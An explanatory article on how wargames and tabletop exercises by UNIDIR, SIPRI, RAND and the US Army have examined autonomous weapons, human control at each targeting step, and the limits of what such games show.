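# Wargaming autonomous weapons: what the games show about military command, from the platoon to the head of government

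## Wargames, levels of command and weapons that choose targets

A wargame is a structured contest in which people make decisions for the opposing sides of a conflict and face the results. Armed forces have used wargames for training and planning since the 1820s, when two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote rules for playing out tactical manoeuvres and the chief of the general staff recommended them to the whole army. An autonomous weapon, once somebody has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Since the late 2010s, armed forces and research institutes have run wargames of battles and crises in which one or both sides have such weapons, often before the weapons exist. They want to know what happens to military command when a machine picks the target, and in particular who still makes decisions, how early, and on what information.

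### How a wargame works

There is no generally accepted definition of a wargame. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) emphasises the players, whose decisions shape events and who then face the changed situation. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* sets three conditions: people make the decisions, they meet obstacles (which the handbook calls "friction"), and they see the consequences of their decisions and have to respond.

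Most games have a friendly team, called Blue, an opposing team, called Red, and a group of referees, called the White cell. A scenario sets out where the players are, what forces they have and what has just happened. In each move, the teams study what they know and give the White cell written orders for their forces. The White cell then works out what happens when both teams' forces carry out their orders, a step called adjudication. Referees may use dice and a combat table, a computer model or expert judgement, and in some games the players argue until they agree on the likely outcome. Each team then hears the results, or only those it could realistically find out, and the next move begins.

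The Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit, which played convoy battles between 1942 and 1945, illustrates the method. Players standing in for escort commanders viewed the game through a screen that hid the U-boats' tracks and showed only what they could have seen at sea. The first games examined how a U-boat would best approach a convoy at night. They suggested that the boats were slipping in among the merchant ships and using them as cover, rather than firing from outside the convoy as the navy had supposed. The games supplied only a hypothesis about the enemy, which the war at sea later confirmed.

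People often use the word wargame for things that lack one of these parts. In a tabletop exercise, experts talk through a scenario with a facilitator, and usually nobody plays an enemy who reacts. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, held six of these in 2020 and 2021 with 198 experts from 75 countries. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) describes how the experts judged what degree of autonomy would suit each step of an attack. Such an exercise collects considered opinions but cannot show whether the experts would keep them if an opponent exploited them.

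A computer simulation runs a model forward in time. It can calculate the results of combat within a wargame, and unlike a wargame it can be run repeatedly with changed inputs. But if software also makes the decisions, the event is not a wargame under the definition in NATO's handbook. A field trial uses real people and equipment on real ground, so it is the place to learn how often a sensor misses or how long a radio link holds. The methods work best together. Between the world wars, the US Navy used live tests of air attack to correct the rules of the board games at its Naval War College, and used the college's rules to improve the umpiring of its manoeuvres at sea.

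### One order, followed down the chain

Command and control means a commander's authority over assigned forces and the means of directing them. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, adopt the US wording, "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander". A command node is any person or headquarters in the chain that receives information, makes decisions and passes on orders. Soldiers group these nodes into three levels of war. At the strategic level, political leaders and the most senior commanders set national aims and decide on the use of force to achieve them. At the operational level, a theatre headquarters links many fights into a campaign. At the tactical level, commanders direct single fights.

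An invented case shows what each node decides about a target. The order in it follows NATO's targeting process, which Ekelhof (2018) reconstructed in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* from doctrine, training courses and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. In *The Human Element in Decisions About the Use of Force*, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) drew much the same process as an iceberg, with the attack as the visible tip. UNIDIR published the Spanish edition, *El elemento humano en las decisiones sobre el uso de la fuerza*, in 2023.

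A neighbour has invaded an allied country, and a head of government decides to send forces. (In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, where every member state has a seat, makes this decision.) The head of government sets the aim, such as pushing the invader back over the border without striking the invader's own territory. Political leaders also approve target sets, broad categories such as ground forces, air defences or ammunition stores. This approval begins the selection of targets because it rules out everything outside those sets, even though nobody at this level has named a specific object to attack. Ekelhof notes that guidance from political leaders is often vague.

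Senior commanders at the strategic level turn the political aim into military objectives and issue rules of engagement, the orders on when, where and against whom units may use force. The rules also set how far down the chain of command the authority to attack extends. At this level, the non-combatant casualty threshold is the number of civilian casualties that an operation may risk before the commander has to ask higher authority for permission. Even when the number is low, somebody has to make a separate legal judgement about whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

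The theatre headquarters, at the operational level, draws up lists of targets. Its commander has turned the guidance into a concrete task, which is to keep the invader's rocket artillery from hitting the river crossings. Analysts study the rocket force as a system of launchers, depots, trucks and radios and look for the part whose loss would weaken it most. Other staff check the intelligence, then check each potential target against the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's aim. The land, air, maritime and special operations commands nominate targets, a board discusses them, and the theatre commander approves, suspends or rejects each one. A separate list names the places that nobody may strike. Specialists then match a weapon to each approved target and estimate the damage to anything nearby, and the commander assigns the target to one of the commands. An ammunition depot at a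 known location can go through this whole process before an aircraft takes off.

Rocket launchers move, so their coordinates would be out of date before the board met. The headquarters therefore approves the type of target and, through the land command, gives a platoon the task of finding and destroying launchers in the forest east of the river. The platoon has a few dozen soldiers with reconnaissance and attack drones, and it decides whether to attack each launcher it finds. Soldiers call this dynamic targeting. The platoon leader faces the same questions as the theatre staff but has minutes to answer them, and works through the targeting cycle of find, fix and track, target, engage, and assess. The platoon spots a vehicle, confirms that it is a launcher, keeps it in view, checks the rules and looks for civilians nearby, releases the weapon or calls off the attack, and then checks the result.

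Higher command does not plan every shot in advance. A platoon that comes under fire shoots back without consulting a target list, and its only guidance from above at that moment is the rules of engagement and the law. UNIDIR's iceberg does not include these encounters.

The order about the launchers is also an example of mission command (*Auftragstaktik* in German), which means telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. Simonetti and Tripodi trace it to Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century Prussian general, who wanted commanders to work from general directives because battlefields had grown beyond what one person could oversee. They worry that modern networks remove this reason for it. A general who can see the same picture as a squad may start directing the squad's movements, and the operational headquarters between them may fall out of use. Their argument rests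 on history and doctrine, with no measurements of how commanders behave, which is one reason to run games in which real officers make the decisions.

### Weapons that select their own targets

According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a Pentagon directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets with no further intervention by an operator, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. States have not agreed on a common definition. The closest is a draft by the United Nations' group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which refers to systems that "identify, select, and engage a target". In November 2026, states agreed only to further talks and left open whether any future rules would bind them, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

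Between a rifle and a fully autonomous weapon lie several arrangements. For their exercises Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand used four.

| Mode of control | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Full direct control | Nothing on its own | Operates the system throughout |
| Human in the loop | Carries out the task, but stops before certain actions | Must approve those actions |
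| Human on the loop | Carries out the task | Supervises, and can correct or abort |
| Human off the loop | Carries out the task | Neither approves nor supervises |

Writers also call the last mode "out of the loop." The modes apply to individual steps of an attack, so one weapon can combine several. The platoon's drone might search the forest with nobody watching but need a soldier's approval before it strikes.

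The labels are less firm than they look in the table. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) points out that no formal taxonomy exists. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) describes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a given area. The entry classes the gun as out of the loop because it selects and engages targets by itself, faster than anybody could follow. A commander can switch it off, as a human on the loop could, but nobody would have time to use that veto, so it is hard to count as control.

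"Autonomous" also differs from "automatic" and "automated", and UNIDIR's exercises illustrated the distinction with a military drone that loses the radio link to its ground station. The loss of signal starts a countdown, an automatic response in which one simple input produces one fixed output. If the link has not come back when the countdown ends, the drone flies to an area that its operators chose before the mission, circles there for a set time and then returns to base or lands at a designated spot. This longer sequence is automated, because people wrote every step of it in advance. A drone with autonomous functions could instead choose where to land by weighing its distance from buildings and people, the obstacles on the ground and the risk of enemy interference along the way. The boundaries between the three are gradual. Systems further along the scale take more variables into account,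 process more data and make more complex choices.

### A decision that moves to an earlier hour

Suppose the platoon now gets a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until its sensors find something to strike, and that it operates with the human off the loop. Before launch, people set the type of target (a stored profile of the launcher), the area (a square of forest ten kilometres on a side), the duration (two hours) and how closely a shape must match the profile. Seventy minutes later, the sensor detects a shape, the software finds that it matches closely enough, and the munition dives.

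People chose launchers as a class of target, but not this particular launcher. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, treat this as the core problem. The surroundings trigger the weapon, so its user does not know at activation which target it will strike, or when, or exactly where. Whatever the platoon leader knew about civilians in the forest is seventy minutes old at impact, and could have been two hours old. Boulanin and colleagues list remedies that include tighter limits on target type, area and time, keeping civilians out of the area, and a supervisor who can step in. Tighter limits on area and time leave the user less to foresee, but presumably also mean that the weapon finds fewer launchers.

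Some weapons already divide the work this way. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, describes Israel's Harpy, which can fly into a designated area without prior intelligence on where a target is. It searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives on a match, but breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. People decided beforehand that active hostile radars are lawful targets, assembled the library and set how confident a match must be. Radar makes this comparatively easy because the emission is itself good evidence of what the object is. A weapon that goes by visual appearance has to rely on features that merely tend to accompany a military target. Sari gives the example of a sensor that mistakes an ice-cream van for a rocket launcher.

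Lawyers disagree about how the shift affects responsibility. As Sari reports it, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the attack begins at activation, and that the user must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful. Sari replies that the duty to verify a target concerns a particular object, and there is no such object yet at activation, so part of the duty must be carried out later, when only the machine is there to do it. On the ICRC's reading, the officer who activates the weapon has to foresee everything and so needs very tight limits. On Sari's, much depends on whether that officer can predict how the system will perform, and hence on the people who designed and tested it, perhaps years before and far outside the chain of command.

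The munition resembles a subordinate under mission command in that somebody gives it a task and some limits and leaves the rest to it. But a platoon leader who finds a launcher parked against the wall of a clinic can work out what the theatre commander would want, even if no order mentioned clinics, whereas the munition applies the limits that people entered before launch.

### Why armed forces study this with games

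It is only partly true that such weapons must be gamed because there are few to observe. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists systems that have been in service for decades and can select and engage targets under defined conditions, including the Phalanx gun on warships and the Patriot air-defence system. But a ship's gun that shoots down an incoming missile reveals little about headquarters and orders, because self-defence involves no elaborate targeting process. Ekelhof sets such systems aside for that reason. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) adds that forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and often under supervision, though these restraints are loosening. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency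 in the Military Domain* cites reports from Ukraine of loitering munitions that strike without human approval in the last stage of flight. There is still little open evidence on how a whole chain of command behaves around such weapons.

Games can supply forces that nobody has. The German army of the 1920s and 1930s, under treaty limits, played map games with units whose equipment its officers had only seen abroad, and then took the most promising ideas into field exercises with substitutes for the forbidden weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence credits these games with the doctrine that the world came to call Blitzkrieg. (Its handbook exists to revive wargaming in Britain, so it naturally dwells on the successes.)

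Wargames also supply an opponent. William McCarty Little of the US Navy wrote in 1912 that the power of the method lay in "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room". A Red player who learns that the munition identifies targets by shape will build decoys, or cover the launchers with tarpaulins and drive them in among farm trucks. A simulation contains such tricks only if a programmer thought of them. Much of what people want to know about these weapons also depends on human choices, such as whether a commander will activate the weapon at all, how large an area to let it search, or how a president will interpret an attack that no officer on the other side specifically ordered.

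The same dependence on human choice limits what a game can establish. Different players, or the same players on another day, will decide differently, so no game repeats exactly. According to both handbooks, wargames do not predict. A game can show that a course of events is plausible, but learning whether it is likely takes further runs and other methods. A poorly informed team also produces poor insights. Admiral Nimitz said in 1950 that so many people had played out the war with Japan at the Naval War College that nothing in it came as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. Players had handled the aircraft and the ships for years, but no one had imagined this use of them.

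Games about autonomous weapons carry a further uncertainty, because they usually use a surrogate AI, a person or simple program that stands in for a system the designers do not have. If the designers assume that a munition recognises a launcher correctly nine times in ten, the game provides evidence about how people would use such a munition, but not about whether a real one would be that accurate.

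## Which steps of an attack experts would hand to a machine

Between September 2020 and June 2021, Persi Paoli and colleagues ran six regional tabletop exercises for UNIDIR. The exercises showed roughly which steps of an attack experts would leave to a machine.

### How the exercises worked

Persi Paoli and colleagues began with UNIDIR's iceberg diagram, by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli. Its visible tip is the execution of the mission, and the layer just below is tactical planning. At the planning stage, planners study the target's size and materials, the daily routines of civilians nearby, how the munition will scatter fragments and the chance of secondary explosions. They also prepare for mishaps, including a loss of communications, and then brief the people who will carry out the mission. After a pilot run, the team set aside everything below the tip so that the experts had time to discuss execution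 in detail.

All four scenarios took place on land, in a war between two states. They differed in whether the target was fixed or mobile, occupied or empty, and in a known or unknown location. They also differed in the risk to civilians and to buildings such as housing, some of which were on a no-strike list.

For every step in every scenario, the experts picked the most suitable of the four modes of control, from full direct control to human off the loop. Technical experts judged suitability by what AI could do at the time or in the near future, military experts by whether autonomy would bring an advantage, and legal experts by whether the law would permit it. Because the groups used different criteria, when lawyers picked tighter control than officers did, that was weak evidence that lawyers are more cautious than officers.

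### From finding a target to assessing the strike

In the earlier example of the platoon hunting rocket launchers in the forest, the drones search for a vehicle (find), then identify it as a launcher and keep it in view (fix and track). UNIDIR's diagram pairs each of these steps with a legal task. Somebody must positively identify the target before any attack. If the situation changes during tracking, for example because a family car pulls up beside the launcher, somebody may have to reassess whether the attack is lawful.

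The experts were most willing to hand these early steps to a machine. Technical and military experts tended to prefer having a human on the loop or off it. Legal experts preferred a human in the loop in the scenarios with more risk to civilians.

In the target step, the platoon leader makes the last checks before an attack, including one on the danger to the platoon. Where the risk to civilians was higher, legal experts leaned towards full direct control, while technical and military experts would also accept a system that needs a person's approval. All three groups accepted looser control where the risk was lower.

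On average, the experts wanted the strictest human control at the engage step, when the platoon releases the weapon or calls off the attack. The exception was a target in a known location with little or no risk to civilians. In that case opinion spread almost evenly across all four modes, and about as many experts wanted a person to operate the weapon throughout as wanted nobody involved. This is far from an endorsement of autonomy, but it suggests that the experts shared no rule that a person must always release the weapon.

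The assess step drew the widest range of answers. Technical and legal experts mostly chose full direct control or a human in the loop, while military experts were split among in, on and off the loop. A likely reason is that the step combines checking pictures to see whether the launcher is burning with deciding whether to strike it again. That decision is the start of another attack, so an expert with it in mind would presumably want a person to make it.

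The experts also pointed out that the right amount of autonomy in one step depends on the steps before and after it. If software finds, identifies and tracks the launchers, the platoon leader who approves each shot sees only the vehicles the software has selected, and mostly has to trust its identification. Strict human control at the engage step is worth much less if the person in control has no other way to check the targets.

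### When the radio link fails

Across all the steps, few experts chose either full direct control or no human involvement. Most chose one of the two options in between, both of which need a working link between operator and weapon. The lawyers thought that approving an attack, or being able to veto it, might be enough control in some circumstances, provided that operator and weapon could communicate at all times.

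Military experts disagreed about autonomous weapons fighting without a link to their commander. Some counted this ability among the important advantages of autonomy. Others objected that without a link, the commander does not know what the weapon is doing and cannot step in.

Both camps were describing the same situation. If the enemy jams communications in the forest, a remotely controlled drone becomes useless, which is the argument for an autonomous one. But a munition that the platoon leader launched with a human on the loop then continues with the human off the loop, although nobody decided that it should. The designers could make it abandon the attack whenever the link drops, but then the enemy could stop it with a jammer. The exercises ended with a call for technical and military measures to keep a weapon within the law when communications fail, but did not settle which ones. On the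 iceberg, lost communications are a matter for the tactical planners, and the team had left out that layer, where an armed force would normally work this out.

### How far to trust the scores

Persi Paoli and colleagues used the scoring to prompt discussion, not to produce statistics, and published broad trends without vote counts. Governments nominated some of the experts and UNIDIR invited the others, so the group was not a sample of any wider population. The scenarios also left out information that some experts called key to their judgement, about their own forces, the enemy's capabilities and the wider operation.

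The lack of an opponent matters most for the early steps, finding and identifying targets. Experts were comfortable letting a machine do these, but an enemy would use decoys and camouflage to disrupt them. The technical scores are probably the most out of date, because they were based on an assumption of gradual progress over the following five to ten years, and many of the technical experts expected AI to remain prone to failure in slightly unfamiliar situations.

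The exercises excluded political decisions to acquire autonomous weapons and the software that helps staffs to plan. Omitting the software leaves a bigger gap than it may seem, because a program that recommends launchers for the theatre headquarters' target list influences which launchers the force attacks, even if a human pilot drops every bomb.

Persi Paoli and colleagues concluded that a system which performs every step without human control or supervision is not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible. This conclusion goes further than the experts' scores. The experts scored the steps one at a time, and there was no scenario in which they clearly wanted to rule out autonomy at every step. The claim that such a system is not technically feasible is also hard to reconcile with Israel's Harpy, which already goes from search to strike by itself, though only against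 radars.

The team listed several questions that the exercises left open, including how "intelligent agents" in the decision process affect the chain of command and whether commanders would tolerate more or less risk from an autonomous weapon than from an ordinary one. The format could hardly have answered either question, because the experts gave their views as individual advisers and had no superiors to satisfy or subordinates awaiting orders.

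### SIPRI's two munitions

In January 2024, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) brought together 25 military lawyers and government policy advisers, along with experts from civil society, academia and the ICRC. They assessed two imaginary loitering munitions, Alpha-100 and Beta-100, meant mainly for places where no operator can contact the weapon after launch (Bruun 2024, *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

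UNIDIR's exercises had varied the amount of human control at each step. SIPRI's team assumed no human control after launch and varied the target, the surroundings and the recognition software. Participants first judged whether any feature of the weapon should rule out its use, then chose the limits they would impose on it in a particular mission. The accuracy figures in the table apply to clear weather and open ground.

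| Version | Target and surroundings | How it recognises targets | Participants' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-100 | Tanks, no civilians | Fixed rules, 85% accurate | Most tolerated it |
| Alpha-100, variation 1 | Tanks between two villages | Machine learning, 95% | About half ruled out machine learning |
| Alpha-100, variation 2 | Pick-up trucks with gun turrets, civilians possible | Machine learning, 88% | All wanted much stricter limits, and more than half would never allow such targets |
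| Beta-100 | Armed soldiers in uniform, in trenches | Machine learning, 85% | Evenly divided |
| Beta-100, variation 2 | Civilians who seem about to use force, judged by weapon and posture | Machine learning, 85% | All found it unacceptable |

A sixth version used facial recognition to hunt senior officers in cities, and served mainly to test views on attacks among civilians.

Participants did not reject a weapon solely because the link was lost. Most tolerated Alpha-100, which can circle over 20 square kilometres for two hours, mainly because a tank can be presumed to remain a lawful target for the whole flight. People can therefore make the legal judgement before launch. But many participants also maintained that control means being able to call off an attack until the last minute. Some would make an exception only for a target such as a large, stationary military installation with no civilians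 around. The two positions are in tension, and Bruun does not report how many participants held both.

Many participants thought 85 per cent accuracy too low for any use. Others wanted to know how the munition would fail, since one that misses and hits bare ground harms nobody. A hypothetical munition might recognise 85 per cent of tanks and mistake 15 per cent of other vehicles for tanks. If it searched an area with two tanks and nothing else, it could at worst overlook them. If the area also held twenty farm trucks, the same accuracy would lead it to flag, on average, 1.7 tanks and three trucks.

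Machine learning raised Alpha-100's accuracy to 95 per cent, but about half the participants still ruled the weapon out. They argued that users could no longer understand how it worked, so they could not properly anticipate or control what it would do. The other half would accept it with tight limits on time and area. Almost everyone rejected software that keeps learning after launch.

Bruun's most useful finding is that participants would often accept one source of unpredictability if the rest of the attack was predictable. The source could be the target (a pick-up truck may stop being a military vehicle), surroundings where civilians might appear, or software that learns. When a scenario had more than one of these, most participants considered it problematic, if not impermissible.

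SIPRI's variations, however, changed several things at once. The version in which Alpha-100 used machine learning also had possible civilians nearby, so the participants' reasons are better evidence than the share who objected. Most participants were specialists in the law of war. They often raised ethical objections, above all to weapons aimed at people, but Bruun found that they rarely explained those objections.

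Most participants in the exercise also thought that responsibility begins well before an officer launches the weapon. They counted programmers, the people who label training data and the officials who buy the system among those responsible, and they wanted states to establish clearly who does what.

### The 2026 compendium

*Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (Afina, 2025) reports that UNIDIR consulted government experts and scholars in The Hague, Brasília, Pretoria and Singapore in the winter of 2024–25. These meetings were part of a wider study, which found scenario exercises an effective way to work out how the law applies to autonomous weapons. Persi Paoli and colleagues then worked with military, technical and legal experts to write 43 scenarios for the 2026 compendium, set on land, at sea and in the air. Twenty-nine take place in an invented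 war between two states, and 14 in a later conflict between one of those states and an armed group.

Each scenario begins with a military task, and an autonomous weapon is only one way to carry it out. In one, a brigade has to secure a residential district on the edge of a city. It believes three adjacent apartment buildings hold an enemy command post, two infantry platoons and an anti-tank team. Smoke is drifting across the district, some civilians are still moving about, and the brigade commander fears that any delay will let the enemy reinforce. An autonomous weapon could strike the known positions, respond to fire from the windows or watch over the troops as they advance.

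Users can then change seven conditions, including the quality of intelligence, visibility, the risk to civilians and the amount of electronic interference. Each can be favourable, adverse or uncertain, which makes 2,187 (3⁷) versions of the scenario for each of the weapon's three roles. The "uncertain" setting improves on the exercises of 2020 and 2021, where the risk to civilians was either low or high, because a commander outside an apartment building often does not know which it is.

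The user guide describes an exercise in eight steps. Users define their purpose, select a scenario, establish the starting conditions and choose a role for the weapon. They then analyse the case, change one or more conditions to see whether their conclusions hold, compare the results and record their findings. Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend starting from the baseline and adding complications gradually. A group that changes one condition at a time can tell which change altered its judgement. This was difficult to do with SIPRI's variations.

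UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) describes the compendium as a source of questions without answers, and it contains no findings about what experts prefer. The paper announces workshops and a digital version. Persi Paoli and colleagues left out command structures, rules of engagement and technical details so that each state can add its own without putting secrets into a shared document. One of their standard questions is what a commander needs to know before deploying an autonomous weapon. Users fill in which commander that is and who can overrule the decision.

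The enemy still does not react, because no live opponent decides when to move the defenders. In the apartment scenario, one of the seven conditions is whether the defenders stay where they are or move quickly between floors, and the facilitator or the users set it.

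## Robot vehicles in ground combat: two tactical games

UNIDIR's experts could only discuss radio jamming, but the enemy could use it in a wargame that the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published in 2020. Remote-controlled robots turned out to be easy to beat in that game. By contrast, in a simulation that the US Army ran in 2019 at Fort Benning, its infantry training base in Georgia, a platoon equipped with robots repeatedly defeated a force three times its size. Much of the difference comes from what the designers assumed about the radio link and the enemy.

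### How RAND put robots into a commercial game

Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, started from a commercial set of rules for modern battles with miniature vehicles, which the ground-combat experts on the team considered detailed enough. In the standard rules, a turn represents five to seven minutes of fighting. One side moves and fires, then the other does. To fire a unit's weapon, a player rolls several six-sided dice, more for a faster-firing weapon, and the score needed depends on the weapon and the range. Depending on the terrain, the target's player may get a roll to escape the hit.

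A designer can represent a machine in such a game through the rules, which determine what a unit may do, and through the engagement statistics, which determine how often its fire succeeds. The statistics depend on how skilled the designer assumes the machine to be. Suppose, for illustration, that a vehicle rolls two dice and each die scores a hit on a five or a six. The chance of at least one hit is 1 − (4/6)², or 56 per cent. If the designer believes that better software would also turn a four into a hit, the chance rises to 75 per cent.

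Tarraf and colleagues changed the rules and the statistics. They added remotely operated vehicles, fully autonomous vehicles, and vehicles with AI that helps build a picture of their surroundings. They also gave the enemy countermeasures, including jamming.

In MilitarySpot's *Bringing Robotic Warfare Into Combat Formations* (2021), two Army specialists, Major Cory Wallace and Kevin Mills, describe a battle set in the Baltic states in the 2030s. The participants played it once with remotely operated robots and once with autonomous ones. Blue, a US rifle company, has crewed vehicles, drones, and light and medium robotic combat vehicles, which are armed and have nobody aboard. It attacks Red, a Russian rifle company defending a position with good cover and concealment. Keller's *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks are...* (2021) reports that Red had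 ordinary armoured vehicles in both games.

### The baseline game: robots on a radio link

In the baseline game, soldiers in crewed control vehicles operated the robots by radio. According to Wallace and Mills, a control vehicle needed a direct line of sight to its robots, lost control of them during a Red electronic attack, and could handle no more than two at a time.

Red could exploit each of these limits. If a robot drives behind a wood, its control vehicle has to move to where it can see the robot again, and Red may be able to see the control vehicle there. This can expose the soldiers whom the robot is supposed to keep away from danger. Red can also jam the link and stop the robots without firing. The limit of two robots per control vehicle prevented Blue from massing them against one Red position, because sending eight robots at the same trench would require four control vehicles close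 enough to see them.

Keller notes that Red can also disable the robots by destroying the vehicle that controls them. Each control vehicle operates two robots, so one good shot takes three vehicles out of the fight. A crewed vehicle has none of these problems, because the people who drive it and fire its gun are inside. Tarraf and colleagues concluded that, compared with both crewed and autonomous vehicles, remotely operated robots had distinct disadvantages that an opponent could easily exploit.

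Jamming in this game seems to have either cut off Blue's control of its robots completely or left it intact. On a real battlefield, the effect depends on distance, terrain, the jammer's power and how well the radio resists it, so a link may slow down or drop out for seconds at a time. The game therefore probably made jamming more decisive than it would often be. More realistic jamming would probably still push the result in the same direction, because any robot that waits for instructions over the radio gives the enemy a reason to attack the radio.

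### The AI game: robots that never failed

In the other game, the robots could move to good firing positions and combine their fire on the enemy on their own. They could also detect, identify and engage targets without human intervention, which makes them fully autonomous weapons. RAND noted that the Army did not yet envision such vehicles and included them as an example of what might become feasible later. Blue's players still decided what the robots were for, but the robots chose which Red vehicles to shoot. Because no operator controlled them, jamming or a hit on a control vehicle would no longer stop an attack.

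According to the RAND report, which Wallace and Mills quote, the autonomous vehicles "never failed to do what the players wanted". Wallace and Mills therefore call the outcome little more than a foregone conclusion. Both men worked on the Army's robotic vehicles and wanted the Army to adopt them soon, so they had a reason to play down a game in which remote control did badly. But they are right here, because the experiment compared remote control, which had faults, with autonomy that always worked. A fairer comparison would include autonomous vehicles that get stuck in ditches or waste ammunition on wrecks.

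In *The Digital Battlefield*, an interview given after the game, lead researcher Tarraf said that real self-driving vehicles worked only in narrow conditions and tended to fail outside them, and that a battlefield lacks the reliable GPS and maps that civilian cars depend on.

The journalist David Axe nevertheless concluded from the game that armies should buy either crewed vehicles or self-steering ones, and perhaps avoid the compromise in between. Wallace and Mills object that an army that waits for full autonomy loses years of practice. Their example is night vision. The devices that US soldiers carried in Vietnam were crude, but the Army kept working out how to fight with them, and by the 1980s and 1990s it boasted that it "owned the night". The analogy is reasonable, but the RAND game can't settle the argument, because it covered a single battle and so couldn't show the effect of years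 of practice.

### Scouts, bait and an enemy who sat still

Blue's players sent their robots ahead as armed scouts, and often explicitly as bait. A defender in good cover is hard to find until it shoots. If Red fires at a robot that drives into view, it gives away its position, and Blue's other vehicles can fire back. Tarraf remarked that nobody would do this with a vehicle full of soldiers. This is the experiment's most interesting result because the designers did not write the tactic into the rules. The players came up with it once they had vehicles they were willing to lose.

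It is less clear how far this would carry over to a real battle. Tarraf and colleagues found that Red could stay in place because reconnaissance and indirect fire (artillery and other weapons that hit targets out of the firer's sight) were relatively limited in the games. With plenty of drones and artillery, Blue could find and shell a stationary company and would have less need to use robots as bait. Red could also learn to let the robots pass and wait for the crewed vehicles behind them.

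Using robot tanks as bait also depends on their price. Keller asks whether they might be too precious to lose, in which case a commander would hesitate to use them this way.

RAND played each version only once, so the dice and the players' personalities may account for some of what happened. In *On the Advantages of Incorporating AI Systems into Wargames*, Barnett, one of the RAND researchers, considers commercial games like these suitable for representing how AI vehicles behave in broad terms, but much less suitable for representing engineering details. A game with five-minute turns, for example, can hardly represent the advantage of a machine that fires two seconds sooner.

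Tarraf and colleagues mainly recommend the method as a way to write better requirements. As they played, soldiers and engineers discussed the robots' limitations, changed how they used the robots, and identified which faults would need fixing before a commander would accept the vehicles.

### Forty soldiers against 120

The Fort Benning project had its answer in its name. In March 2019, the Army announced that it wanted to show a path towards a robot-equipped infantry platoon ten times as effective as the existing one, according to C4ISRNET's *Can robots make an Army platoon 10 times as effective?* The project became known as 10X. Before any building of prototypes, the base's Maneuver Battle Lab tried the idea in a computer simulation in the autumn of 2019. (Breaking Defense's *AI & Robots Crush Foes In Army Wargame* dates it to September and Inside Defense to November.)

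Captain Philip Belanger commanded the platoon of 40 simulated soldiers, and three lieutenants and a staff sergeant each led a squad. Their mission was to drive out a company of about 120 defenders, whom other players controlled. The software, OneSAF, calculates whether an attack leaves each simulated soldier unhurt, wounded or dead. It also shows players only what their own troops could know. Breaking Defense, which interviewed Belanger, reports that the team first fought with an ordinary platoon, partly to get used to the software, and did badly.

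The organisers then added dozens of drones and ground robots, and the platoon won repeatedly without losing any human soldiers. With the robots, it could find and attack defenders at 5,000 metres, while an ordinary platoon could engage the enemy at about 500 metres.

In the first attempts, the drones flew ahead and found the defenders, but they carried too little firepower to destroy them, and the slower ground robots were still on their way. Red's players noticed the drones and used the wait to prepare their defences. Blue still won, though less decisively than it had hoped. By about the second or third run with the new equipment, Belanger's team had learned to hold the drones back and send them in with the ground robots.

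Belanger said that over the runs, the team added more control measures and more of "a human in the loop". So the players took more control as they gained experience, at least over where and when the robots attacked. Breaking Defense does not report who approved each shot, so it is unclear how much target selection the players left to the robots.

More control doesn't always help. Breaking Defense reports that in virtual games the Army ran with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, soldiers slowed their reactions and narrowed their tactics by trying to micromanage their drones and ground robots. Belanger's team was coordinating the arrival of whole groups of machines, which is a different job from steering each one.

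### Where the factor of ten comes from

Breaking Defense describes the result as roughly a tenfold increase in combat power. Combat power has no standard unit, and the simulation's figures can yield several different multiples.

| Measure | Conventional force | Platoon with robots | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at which it can attack | 500 m | 5,000 m | 10 times |
| Area within that distance | 0.8 km² | 79 km² | 100 times |
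| Attackers per defender | 3, the traditional minimum | One third | 9 times |
| Soldiers for this mission | More than 600, a battalion | 40 | At least 15 times |

The area grows a hundredfold because it depends on the square of the distance (πr²). None of these multiples measures how much better the same soldiers fought because of the robots. The lab could measure that only by comparing the two platoons' losses and successes over many battles against equally prepared opponents.

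The order of the runs also favoured the robots. The players fought without robots while they were still learning the software, and with robots once they had some practice. Nearly a dozen battles with one team are enough to show that the team improved, but not how much of the improvement came from the robots rather than from practice.

The Army later made a larger claim when it funded five companies to build prototypes. It announced that the modelling had "demonstrated" that such a platoon could operate over the same time and space as a 600-soldier battalion, Inside Defense reports. But covering the same ground is much less than doing everything a battalion does there. Even with long-range drones, forty soldiers could not search a town or guard several hundred prisoners.

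### People in the part of the AI

The platoon's most important piece of equipment was a system that did not exist, which Ted Maciuba, the deputy director of robotics requirements at Fort Benning, called a "platoon artificial intelligence cloud". It was supposed to direct the robots and condense everything their sensors detected into a picture that one person could understand. It would run on small servers spread among the robots and perhaps the soldiers, so that losing one server would not bring down the rest.

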